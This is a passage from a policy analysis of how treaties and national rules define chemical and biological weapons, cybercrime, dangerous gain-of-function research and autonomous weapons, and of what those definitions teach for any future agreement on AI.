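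The Moscow theatre siege of 2002 showed the danger of the wider reading. Russian forces used a fentanyl derivative there. Such drugs act on the central nervous system and can sedate people, but they can also stop them breathing. Police who pump a drug into a building cannot control each person's dose as a doctor can.

In December 2021 the OPCW's members adopted an understanding that using chemicals that act on the central nervous system as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran were among the opponents. They argued that the majority was in effect rewriting the treaty without following its amendment procedure, and that the treaty contained no category of chemicals "acting on the central nervous system".

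The complaint about the category is partly justified, since coffee and alcohol also act on the central nervous system, but in practice the dispute concerns a fairly small group of powerful sedatives and anaesthetics. The objection about procedure is more serious. The 2021 decision shows what most governments think the treaty means, but with ten votes against it, it is weak evidence of the agreement among the parties that would settle the question. Supporters of a stricter rule object instead that the decision covers only aerosols and does not expressly stop a government from developing these drugs for police use.

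### The biological convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies the same test. It bans biological agents and toxins unless protection, disease prevention or another peaceful purpose justifies their type and quantity. It also bans equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The treaty does not define a biological weapon any further or list any agents. Tuzmukhamedov points out in the United Nations legal note *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* that the treaty does not define "peaceful purposes" either, beyond giving a few examples of what is allowed.

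This has kept the convention up to date. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a report on negotiations in Geneva, observes that the convention covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. The convention would also cover an AI-designed virus made as a weapon.

But the convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The programme clearly violated Article I as written, and a more detailed definition would not have exposed it.

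Quantity is also a less useful clue in biology than in chemistry, because bacteria multiply and chemicals such as phosgene do not. A laboratory can keep a small starter culture for vaccine research and grow a dangerous amount from it within days, so a country does not need to keep a stockpile that inspectors could find.

### Why the verification protocol failed

Governments set up the Ad Hoc Group to try to give the convention a verification system. The group began negotiating a protocol in Geneva in 1995. Its mandate had four parts: measures to promote compliance, voluntary exchanges of information, "definitions of terms and objective criteria", and trade and scientific cooperation. Russia had insisted on the part about definitions.

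Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that Russia wanted the protocol to define more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon", "biological agent" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention only because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed threshold quantities of pathogens and toxins. A facility with less than the threshold would be presumed to comply, while a larger amount would be initial evidence of a violation.

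Such thresholds would have resembled the IAEA's significant quantities, but the IAEA does not presume that smaller amounts of plutonium are innocent. Ward infers that Russia wanted to replace the test of intent with "safe harbors" in which a weapons programme could operate without challenge. Whatever Russia's motive, a laboratory could have stayed below the threshold while preparing to grow more of an agent, and any agent missing from a definitive list could have appeared lawful.

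The BWC Ad Hoc Group never agreed on the definitions. In one draft, even the heading "Definitions" is in brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text that defined biological weapons and peaceful purposes by repeating the wording of Article I, but Russia was dissatisfied.

Many developing countries also considered Western controls on exports of biological equipment discriminatory. Some, led by Iran, wanted the protocol to abolish the Australia Group, through which mainly Western exporters coordinate their rules. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, which might have uncovered an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk.

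On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could make it acceptable. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued mainly that the draft copied the chemical treaty, whose methods did not suit biology (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, *Washington File*, 2001). The precursors of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants. Governments can declare them all, and any undeclared plant is suspicious. But the United States alone had thousands and possibly tens of thousands of biological facilities that might be relevant, and the list kept changing. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. Mahley also feared that inspections would reveal commercial secrets and details of American defences against biological attack.

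In 2010, Mahley called the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). His point about numbers is a strong argument against trying to inspect every relevant laboratory, but a weaker one against investigating a particular outbreak or a suspect site, which the United States supported in principle. American secrecy also made other governments suspicious. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to study the threat. Officials considered this defensive, but critics doubted that the convention allowed anyone to build such a device.

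Accounts differ on how close the protocol was to success. Ward says a "train wreck" was already approaching by April 2001. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the session ended in May with applause and some sense of accomplishment. Ward had an interest in defending his government, but he cites a joint statement of 4 May in which China, Pakistan, Iran and others listed "wide differences" over definitions, visits, investigations and exports. The group worked by consensus, so any of these differences could have stopped an agreement.

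Definitions were therefore a real obstacle, but probably a secondary one. The United States would have rejected the inspections even if Russia had dropped its demands. Mahley mentioned definitions only briefly, near the end of the speech. The United States wanted to keep Article I as vague as it was, and Mahley opposed "fixing the meaning of terms" because this could narrow the ban while technology was changing quickly.

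### The talks in 2026

Verification remained largely off the agenda until 2022, when the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention. By February 2026 all of them accepted that another group should study compliance and verification after the 2027 review conference, but they disagreed over its scope. The United States wanted the group to concentrate on Article I and on Article II's duty to destroy or convert weapons, while many others wanted verification to apply more widely, in some cases to Article X's promises of scientific cooperation. The parties also disagreed about whether to specify that any measures must be legally binding.

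The talks resumed in August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on the opening day delegations refused to confirm passages they had accepted informally. By the end of the week, they had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report. They settled most of the disputed wording on the scope of verification by borrowing language from Article I.

Delegates resolved a smaller ambiguity more easily. Earlier review conferences had asked governments to report "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. The versions in the other five official languages meant every two years, so delegates corrected the English.

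Export controls are still deeply contested, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes. Iran and Russia have raised the main objections to the draft in recent sessions, and any country can block the report. All agreed passages are provisional until the parties accept the whole text. The working group's final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, the convention will still have no inspectors, because the proposed group on verification would begin work only after the 2027 conference.

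## Cybercrime: agreeing on offences instead of the concept

Governments have cooperated against cybercrime for more than twenty years without defining the word. Their main treaty is the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. Countries outside Europe can also join.

The Budapest Convention (Council of Europe, *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025) uses "cybercrime" in its title and preamble, but Article 1 defines only "computer system", "computer data", "service provider" and "traffic data". Articles 2 to 10 list conduct that each party must make a crime. Most of the list concerns attacks on computers and data, such as breaking into a system, intercepting private transmissions, damaging data, or selling tools for these purposes. The rest covers forgery and fraud by computer, child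 sexual abuse material, and commercial-scale copyright infringement.

A court therefore has to decide, for example, whether someone intentionally entered a computer system "without right", but never whether this was cybercrime. National laws can still differ slightly, because a country may require that the intruder broke through security measures or had a dishonest purpose. Exploring an unprotected database out of curiosity might therefore be a crime in one country but not in another.

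The convention's investigative powers apply to many more crimes than the offences it lists. Under Article 14, police must be able to order companies to preserve data, and to search computers, when they need electronic evidence of any crime. If a murderer planned a killing by text message, police can use these powers to obtain the messages. The main exception is intercepting the content of communications, which each country limits to serious offences it chooses. It is sensible for the powers to be broader than the list, because a message on a phone can be evidence of almost any crime. The listed offences need precise wording because people go to prison for them.

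### Keeping a text from 2001 usable

The drafters finished the treaty before smartphones were common, and by 2010 some lawyers thought newer criminal tools had made many of its provisions outdated. In December 2012 the parties' committee decided to issue guidance notes instead of amending the treaty. The notes explain how the existing articles apply to new problems. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025) describes them as reflecting the parties' "common understanding" of the treaty, which gives them weight under the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation.

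By August 2025 there were 14 notes. One establishes that "computer system" includes smartphones and tablets, according to the Council of Europe. Others deal with botnets (networks of hijacked computers), spam and election interference.

The Council of Europe's *Aspects of ransomware covered by the Budapest Convention* (2022) shows how the method works. Suppose a gang encrypts a hospital's patient records and demands money to unlock them. Writing software for this purpose is misuse of devices. A fake email that tricks an employee into opening the software may be computer-related forgery. Entering the network is illegal access, and encrypting the records is data interference. If the hospital's network stops working, that is also system interference. The note also treats the gang's profit as computer-related fraud. This offence fits least well, since the hospital knows why it is paying, but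 the article requires only a dishonest intent to gain and a loss caused by interfering with data or a computer.

The ransom demand itself is extortion, which is not on the convention's list of offences. The note leaves extortion to national law, but police can still use the convention's powers to gather electronic evidence of it.

This works because the drafters described what an attacker does to data and computers, and said little about the technology. But the committee can only interpret the list of offences. For instance, it could not use a guidance note to criminalise publishing intimate images without consent, which the convention does not cover. When some governments wanted to criminalise racist and xenophobic material online, they had to write a separate protocol in 2003. The United States, whose constitution protects much of this speech, has not joined it.

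### How much cooperation the list has produced

The convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, and another 13 countries had been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The convention's offences have become the usual model for cybercrime law, and they make dual criminality easier to satisfy because all the parties punish roughly the same conduct.

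There is less evidence about results. *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*, published by the Council of Europe, credits the treaty with letting "hundreds of practitioners" build relationships that help in specific cases, including emergencies. That is plausible, but it doesn't measure arrests or convictions. In 2014 the committee's own evaluation found that requests for evidence commonly took six to 24 months, and that investigators abandoned many of them. A definition of cybercrime would not have sped up the requests. A second protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, addresses the delay by letting investigators ask a service provider in another country for a subscriber's details.

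Bartoli judges in *Cybersecurity and the Fight against Cybercrime* that criminal law has proved insufficient, and notes that the European Union has turned to preventive rules for critical infrastructure. The convention's list of offences also does little about criminals in countries unwilling to cooperate. Most major ransomware groups have links to Russia, which never joined the convention.

### Russia's alternative

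Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 and helped draft the Budapest Convention. It later objected to Article 32, which lets investigators obtain data stored in another country if a person authorized to disclose it consents. Russia called this a threat to sovereignty. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the convention's committee, argues in Just Security that Russia really objected because it wanted to control information. He is defending his own treaty, but Russia's other agreements support his claim. In 2009 it joined China and four Central Asian states in an agreement treating information that "distorts the perception of the political system" as a threat.

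In December 2019 the UN General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to negotiate a treaty on "countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes". This phrase could cover any crime in which somebody uses a phone, including posting an opinion that a government has banned. Russia came to oppose the word "cybercrime", although Russia's own 2016 draft had used it, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* points out. For a time the negotiating text contained both terms in brackets, as the UN's *Consolidated negotiating document* shows.

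The choice of term was part of a larger dispute about speech. Just Security reports that Russia, China, Iran and India wanted the treaty to punish speech they believed promoted terrorism or extremism or threatened national security. A coalition of mostly democratic countries wanted a narrow treaty modelled on the Budapest Convention, and largely got it. The title was a compromise. "United Nations Convention against Cybercrime" is followed by a 28-word subtitle about "certain crimes" committed through information and communications technology and electronic evidence of "serious crimes".

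The final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), defines 15 terms but still does not define cybercrime. Articles 7 to 17 set out the offences, dropping copyright infringement and adding the grooming of children, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering. They do not include extremism or subversion.

Some states objected even to the narrower list. Qatar, the first country to ratify, refused to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar said the articles contradicted Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values.

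### Scope by length of sentence

The UN convention also requires countries to help one another obtain electronic evidence of any "serious crime", even if the crime is not on the list. It defines a serious crime as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Extradition applies only to the listed offences.

The four-year rule comes from the UN convention of 2000 against organised crime. That treaty generally requires the crime to cross borders and involve an organised group, but the cybercrime convention requires neither for sharing evidence, so a crime committed by one person acting alone in one country can qualify.

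The maximum sentence is a measurable proxy for seriousness. Anyone can look it up, and governments do not have to agree on which crimes are grave. But each government sets the figure itself and can change it by passing a law, unlike the mass of its plutonium. It could, for example, raise the maximum penalty for insulting the president from three years to four. An AI treaty would have the same problem if its duties depended on a risk category that each government assigned to its own models.

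A government that punishes such insults with up to five years in prison can submit a request under the convention for a critic's emails held by a company abroad, because the offence is a serious crime in its own law. The core human-rights objection is that the treaty leaves political-speech offences off its list but still lets governments use its evidence rules to pursue them. CEPA, an American policy institute, reports that the more than 40 governments of the Freedom Online Coalition warned that the proposed treaty could become a tool of repression at home and abroad. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* objects that negotiators deliberately left key definitions open and put off many of the most important questions.

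Supporters answer that police need the evidence. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) cites a 2018 survey in which authorities needed electronic evidence in at least 85% of criminal investigations and requested evidence from across a border in at least 55%. The EU and its members have no cooperation agreements with many of the countries involved. The Commission regards the four-year minimum as a safeguard because it keeps out minor cases and prevents requests from overwhelming national authorities. The Commission also expects the treaty to help developing countries build up their police and courts. CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised at the signing ceremony that no country would be "left defenceless".

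The treaty's supporters also point to its protections. Article 6 rules out any interpretation that permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. A country can refuse to share evidence if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, if helping would harm its essential interests, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. The Commission notes that few treaties on criminal cooperation let countries refuse requests for evidence for this last reason. It also considers that countries cannot use reservations to opt out of the human-rights safeguards.

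These protections should let a democracy reject the request for the critic's emails. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, therefore goes too far in suggesting that Russia could force the United States to assist it, especially since the United States has not signed the treaty. But a country may still have to preserve the emails for at least 60 days even if the conduct is legal there, unless it has reserved the right to refuse or has another ground for refusing. More seriously, the treaty lets each government decide whether to refuse an abusive request. If both countries imprison people for insulting their leaders, dual criminality does not block the request, and neither has much reason to invoke Article 6 against the other. They can also keep the request confidential, so the critic may never learn of it.

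### Signatures, ratifications and the next protocol

The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime* (2024). Seventy-two states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. GI-TOC, a research group on organised crime, thought the treaty would soon get the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force.

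Progress has been slower than that. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that the convention had 96 signatories but only three ratifications by 4 December 2026. The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Germany, Canada, India, Indonesia and Norway signed during 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Russia's government planned to submit the treaty to parliament by the end of the year, with reservations. Since the convention is not in force, nobody yet knows how governments will use the four-year rule.

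The dispute over speech has already resumed. When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also agreed to negotiate a protocol that could add further offences, and governments will meet on this in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Russia's draft, which includes extremism, public disorder and offences involving "historical content". The draft also has a residual clause that would preserve the criminalisation of any other intentional unlawful act that is committed through information technology and causes substantial harm. With that clause, the list of offences would hardly limit what the treaty covers.

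The European Union wants any new offences to be clearly defined and specific to computers. Britain wants governments to show first that no international framework, including the convention, already covers the conduct. Norway opposes new offences where the technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of a crime.

China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Anjum and Abdalla note that the convention's wording is technology-neutral, so it can already apply when someone uses AI to commit a listed offence such as fraud. The Chinese proposal would also cover falsehoods that are not part of any listed crime. Governments would then have to agree on what counts as false or let each country decide for itself.

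## Dangerous biological research: lists of agents and experiments

The Biological Weapons Convention permits research with a peaceful purpose, but some peaceful research produces results that could help someone make a weapon. A study of how flu becomes contagious may help doctors recognise a dangerous strain early, but also show someone how to create one. Officials call such work "dual-use research of concern". A US advisory board defined the term in 2007 as research that experts can reasonably expect to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

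Oversight of this research is mainly national. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a guidance framework in 2022, but it is not binding and leaves each country to decide which experiments need review. The American rules are therefore weak evidence about whether states could agree on a definition, but better evidence about how such definitions work, because US officials have tried several ways to define which experiments need review since 2004.

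### Seven kinds of experiment and fifteen agents

In 2001 Australian researchers described an attempt to make an infectious contraceptive for controlling mice. They added a gene for an immune-signalling molecule to mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. To their surprise, the altered virus killed mice with a natural resistance to mousepox, and about half of the mice they had vaccinated. The worry was that somebody could alter smallpox in the same way and defeat the vaccine.

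The mousepox paper was one of the cases behind a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, usually called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report recommended that experts review seven classes of experiment before the work began: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make a microbe more virulent, help it spread, change the species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee did not limit the classes to particular germs, so they covered mousepox as well as smallpox.

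The government adopted a policy of this kind only in March 2012, and the policy added a list of agents. Research needed special review only if it involved one of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, anthrax or highly pathogenic bird flu, and might also produce one of seven effects. The effects resembled Fink's classes: making the agent more harmful, weakening immunity to it, making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect, making it more stable or easier to spread, changing the hosts or tissues it infects, making a host population more susceptible, and recreating an extinct agent. The 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the research they funded. A second policy, which The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* covered in September 2014, required researchers and their institutions to look for such work themselves.

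Suppose a laboratory wants to learn which mutations would let plague bacteria survive a common antibiotic. Plague is one of the 15 listed agents and resistance to treatment is one of the seven effects, so the lead researcher must refer the project to a review committee at the university. The committee decides whether others could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm. If it thinks so, the university and the funding agency agree on a plan to reduce the risk, perhaps by using a weakened strain or tightening security, and the research can usually go ahead. If another laboratory planned the same experiment with tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year, the policy would not require anyone to consider whether the results could be misused, because tuberculosis is not on the list.

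The list of agents let most biologists see within a minute that the policy did not concern them. But the list would not have covered the mousepox experiment, and it did not cover a later one with horsepox. By 2016 a Canadian team had built live horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered by mail, for about $100,000. Scientists believe horsepox is extinct in the wild, and the company that funded the work wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Recreating an extinct agent was one of the seven effects, but horsepox was not one of the 15 agents, and the American policy did not apply to privately funded work in Canada anyway.

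Neither virus posed much danger to people, but both cases raised the concern that someone could apply the same method to smallpox. A list of dangerous materials is badly suited to catching research that yields dangerous knowledge from safer materials.

### The bird flu papers

The government published its list of 15 agents on 29 March 2012, the day an advisory board met to reconsider two papers on H5N1 bird flu. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams with American funding investigated whether it could become more transmissible, using ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. In Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier's group introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could travel through the air between cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of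 Wisconsin–Madison put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the 2009 pandemic flu virus, producing a hybrid that also spread through the air.

The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in 2011, and the government referred both to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the Fink report had proposed. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the methods and the specific mutations. The board could only advise, but the journals agreed to wait. Flu researchers also voluntarily halted such experiments until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

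In February 2012 a WHO meeting that included many flu specialists favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reviewed revised manuscripts on 29 and 30 March and reversed its position. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

Several things had changed. Fouchier's revised paper made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Officials had briefed the board in private, and members had heard that knowing the mutations could help health authorities watch for them in wild viruses. The government had also found no workable way to send the omitted details only to scientists who needed them. These are respectable reasons, although board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had designed the agenda to produce the result.

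Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which treated submitting his manuscript to an American journal as an export of controlled know-how. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. European export rules exempt basic scientific research, but a Dutch court held in 2013 that his work did not qualify. An appeal court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds. Two allied governments had thus applied unrelated tests to the same paper, since American security experts assessed its potential for misuse and Dutch customs lawyers assessed whether it was basic science.

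Deciding case by case let the board consider details that no list would have mentioned. But it gave other researchers little guidance, since the members never stated a rule that explained both votes, and a third of them disagreed about one of the papers. The board also reviewed the papers after the experiments were done, when officials could still influence publication but it was too late to prevent the viruses from being made.

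### Towards a test of expected harm

In October 2014, three weeks after issuing its policy for institutions, the government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS, as The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reported. SARS and MERS were not on the list of 15. According to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, the pause applied to work that would make these viruses more pathogenic, or more transmissible among mammals by respiratory droplets.

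A December 2017 framework ended the pause and stopped naming viruses. Officials now had to identify projects likely to create an enhanced version of a "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to be highly virulent and to spread uncontrollably among people. The virulence condition was too strict. Covid-19 has a low fatality rate but spread so easily that it did enormous damage, and in 2022 the advisory board proposed extending reviews beyond highly lethal pathogens (Zimmer and Mueller, *New York Times*, 2022).

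The framework also allowed a bitter argument over experiments in Wuhan. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had helped pay for work there that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH staff decided that the framework did not apply because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul called the work gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Another senior NIH official told Congress in 2024 that the answer depended on the definition, and that NIH had funded such research in the generic sense of the term. The viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

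Some experiments fell outside the rules because of who funded them. In 2022 Boston University researchers gave an early strain of the Covid-19 virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant. University officials said the federal rules did not cover the study because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

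The government tried to close some of these gaps in May 2024 with a single policy covering two categories of research. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, with a much longer list of agents and nine effects. Category 2 was work reasonably anticipated to create a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential", or to revive an extinct one, if this might seriously threaten public health or national security. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the drafters chose that term for the pathogens because "gain of function" was somewhat vague. An outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if scientists in the field would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They did not have to be confident it would happen, but an outcome they considered highly unlikely did not count.

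NIH instructed researchers to make this judgement first and a committee at their institution to then check it. The researchers understand the experiment best, but they also want it to go ahead. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they judge their own models. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that it "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments that need review. Both were probably right, since a clearer policy can still require more reviews.

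### "Dangerous gain-of-function research"

The 2024 policy never took full effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to replace it. The order revived the older phrase "gain-of-function research", now with "dangerous" in front. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines this as research on any infectious agent or toxin that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant societal consequences". The outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects of 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) also notes the similarity.

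The order thus kept the list of effects, removed the list of agents, and did not say which societal consequences were significant. It also carried a much heavier penalty, because a project it covered lost its funding. Under the 2014 policy, a project that involved a listed agent and a listed effect went to a committee at the researcher's institution, so researchers whose projects were covered unnecessarily lost little more than time.

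NIH staff soon disagreed over how to apply it. The infectious disease institute identified projects that might fit the definition, assessed them, and removed those it thought did not. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list instead. NIH said the staff had made the assessment "inappropriately", in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. But someone has to make such an assessment, because the definition depends partly on whether a project could have significant consequences.

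NIH paused more than 40 awards in mid-2025. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned the disease. The pause also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). ASM, the American microbiologists' society, protested that the affected research already received close scrutiny. Memoli's caution would be easy to defend for a few weeks while officials identified the dangerous projects, but it became harder to justify as the replacement policy, due within 120 days of the order, took more than fourteen months.

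The United States Government (2026) finally issued that policy on 20 July 2026, replacing those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its drafters describe a shift from lists to risk, although the policy keeps its list of seven outcomes. The tuberculosis experiment that escaped review under the 2014 policy now meets two of the criteria. The tuberculosis bacterium is a "biological agent", as is almost any microbe that can harm a person, animal or plant, and drug resistance is a listed outcome. Whether the experiment needs review therefore depends on a judgement about whether it could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

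One reviewer might say that an escaped drug-resistant strain could eventually do that. Another might answer that tuberculosis spreads slowly, that doctors can usually treat it, and that resistant strains already circulate in many countries. Under the policy, reviewers must also weigh the possible medical benefits against the harm, so two who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether the definition applies.

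If it does apply, this project cannot receive federal money, because its purpose is to produce a listed outcome. Where the outcome would be an accident, the ban covers research with a "substantial risk" of it, but research that "could potentially" lead to it may receive funding once an independent board confirms that the ban does not cover it. The policy never defines "substantial risk". It also requires a plan for reducing the danger of such projects, but states that this is not a plan for allowing them.

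Researchers must attest in writing to their own reading of these words before they apply for a grant. The independent board may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which researchers report nothing. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise the problem, both the scientist and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. The mousepox team would have had to apply this rule to a result nobody had foreseen. Such penalties should discourage careless attestations, but they also give a cautious university good reason to avoid harmless projects that come close to meeting the definition.

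The broad wording does make it easier to include new dangers. A footnote extends the ban to "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which no list of known pathogens would contain. Scientists may still design new biological agents with software, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution of concern, but the policy applies once they propose to make one that meets the definition. The ban binds only institutions that receive federal money. Others are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, and stopping all such research would require a new law.

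Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, said that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM said shutting down such broadly defined categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The vagueness suggests that a broad test needs worked examples, which officials have been slow to supply. It does not justify returning to the list of 15 agents, which would miss the next experiment like the mousepox one.

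The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says flagged projects will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of regulatory changes, still told researchers to watch for that guidance in mid-November, about sixteen months after the pause began.

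## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks without an agreed definition

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that can find and attack a target without a person choosing that target. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and incendiary weapons. These talks are probably the closest precedent for negotiations on advanced AI, because autonomous weapons are partly software, the technology changes quickly, and some of the countries whose consent matters most are developing it.

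### From expert meetings to a draft

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group adopted eleven non-binding principles, one of which is that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Two years later it could not agree on a report, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021).

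In 2023 governments gave the group the new task of formulating, by consensus, elements of an "instrument", "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about binding rules could still begin drafting. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and kept revising it. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

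AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed text as "defining" the weapons. The chair more cautiously called the wording a "working characterization". The report leaves states free to reach a different understanding later, so they still have no settled legal definition.

A review conference of all 128 parties then considered the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push for a binding protocol. On 21 November the conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the mandate uses "elaborate" because some countries objected to the word "negotiate". The conference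 president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP that the drafters should also work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate instead of banning.

### One weapon under four definitions

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. The crew gives it a search area of ten square kilometres and images of several types of tank. After an hour it matches a shape on the ground to one of the images and dives. The crew can call off the attack by radio, but nobody chose that particular tank. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, hunts radar transmitters in much the same way.

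Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, the munition is autonomous because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The crew can call off the attack, which makes the munition "operator-supervised", but this is still a kind of autonomous weapon. If the crew had instead identified a particular column of tanks and sent the munition to hit one of them, it would be semi-autonomous, because a person would have selected the group of targets.

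British military doctrine published in 2017 required much more of an autonomous system, which had to be capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own way to bring about a desired result. The munition only compares images, so it would have counted as merely automated. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition was out of step with those of most other governments. By 2023 Britain had no official definition.

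China's definition is the most demanding. In a position paper submitted to the group in 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: a lethal payload, no human intervention or control during the entire task, no way for anyone to terminate the task once it starts, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn that could take the weapon beyond human expectations. The munition has a lethal payload and arguably operates without human intervention or control. But the crew can stop it, it attacks only tanks, and it does not learn, so it is not a lethal autonomous weapon under China's definition.

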